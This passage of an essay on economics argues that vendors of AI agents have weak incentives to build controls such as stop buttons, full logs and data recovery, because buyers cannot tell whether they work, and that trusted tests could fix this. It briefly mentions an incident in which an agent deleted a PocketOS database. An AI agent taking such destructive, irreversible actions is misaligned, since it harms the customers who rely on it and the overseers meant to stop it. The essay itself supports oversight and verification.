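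Even when buyers value control, vendors may have little incentive to provide it if buyers can't tell which controls work. Suppose a working stop button is worth £6 a month to a customer and costs the vendor £4. If only half of the advertised buttons work, a customer who can't tell them apart should pay no more than £3 extra. A vendor that provides a working button then loses at least £1 per customer each month, while one that provides a fake keeps most of the £3. As honest vendors stop offering the buttons, an advertised button becomes worth even less to buyers. Used-car markets have the same problem when buyers can't distinguish good cars from bad ones.

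There is also evidence that customers care about control as well as convenience. Agents are spreading fastest in organisations, where administrators and security teams have a say. Anthropic at first kept auto mode optional for Enterprise customers to give their administrators time to review it, which would make little sense if those customers cared only about convenience. It also paid for outside tests and published a comparison with a competitor, so it evidently expects measured safety to attract buyers, although a vendor can choose which results to publish. Public failures can also lead vendors to add safeguards. After the PocketOS deletion became public, Railway extended its recovery period to cover deletions made through the route the agent had used.

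Real control can also make an agent more useful. Sensible people won't leave an agent running overnight if it might delete the database, so a gate that blocks dangerous actions lets them delegate more. This is partly why auto mode sells. Its customers get fewer interruptions and, according to Anthropic's evidence, fewer dangerous commands, so the vendor can offer both safety and convenience.

The two sides are partly describing different controls. Vendors have good commercial reasons to improve controls that customers use every day or whose failure obviously costs customers money, such as approvals and permission settings. They have less reason to improve a stop that reaches every subagent, a complete log for the employer or a tested way to recover data, because most customers never need these and can't tell whether they work until they do need them. Vendors can sell customers a feeling of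 control nearly as easily as working versions of these features, and it is cheaper to provide.

Tests that buyers trust could make a working stop button profitable to build. In the example above, a customer who could confirm that the stop works would pay up to £6 for it, and the vendor would earn up to £2 a month instead of losing £1. A small bookkeeping firm has little influence over a large vendor, but a company buying thousands of licences can make payment depend on a test of whether the agent stops when told to midway through a task. If the vendor then fixes the product for everyone, the small firm also gets a working stop button.
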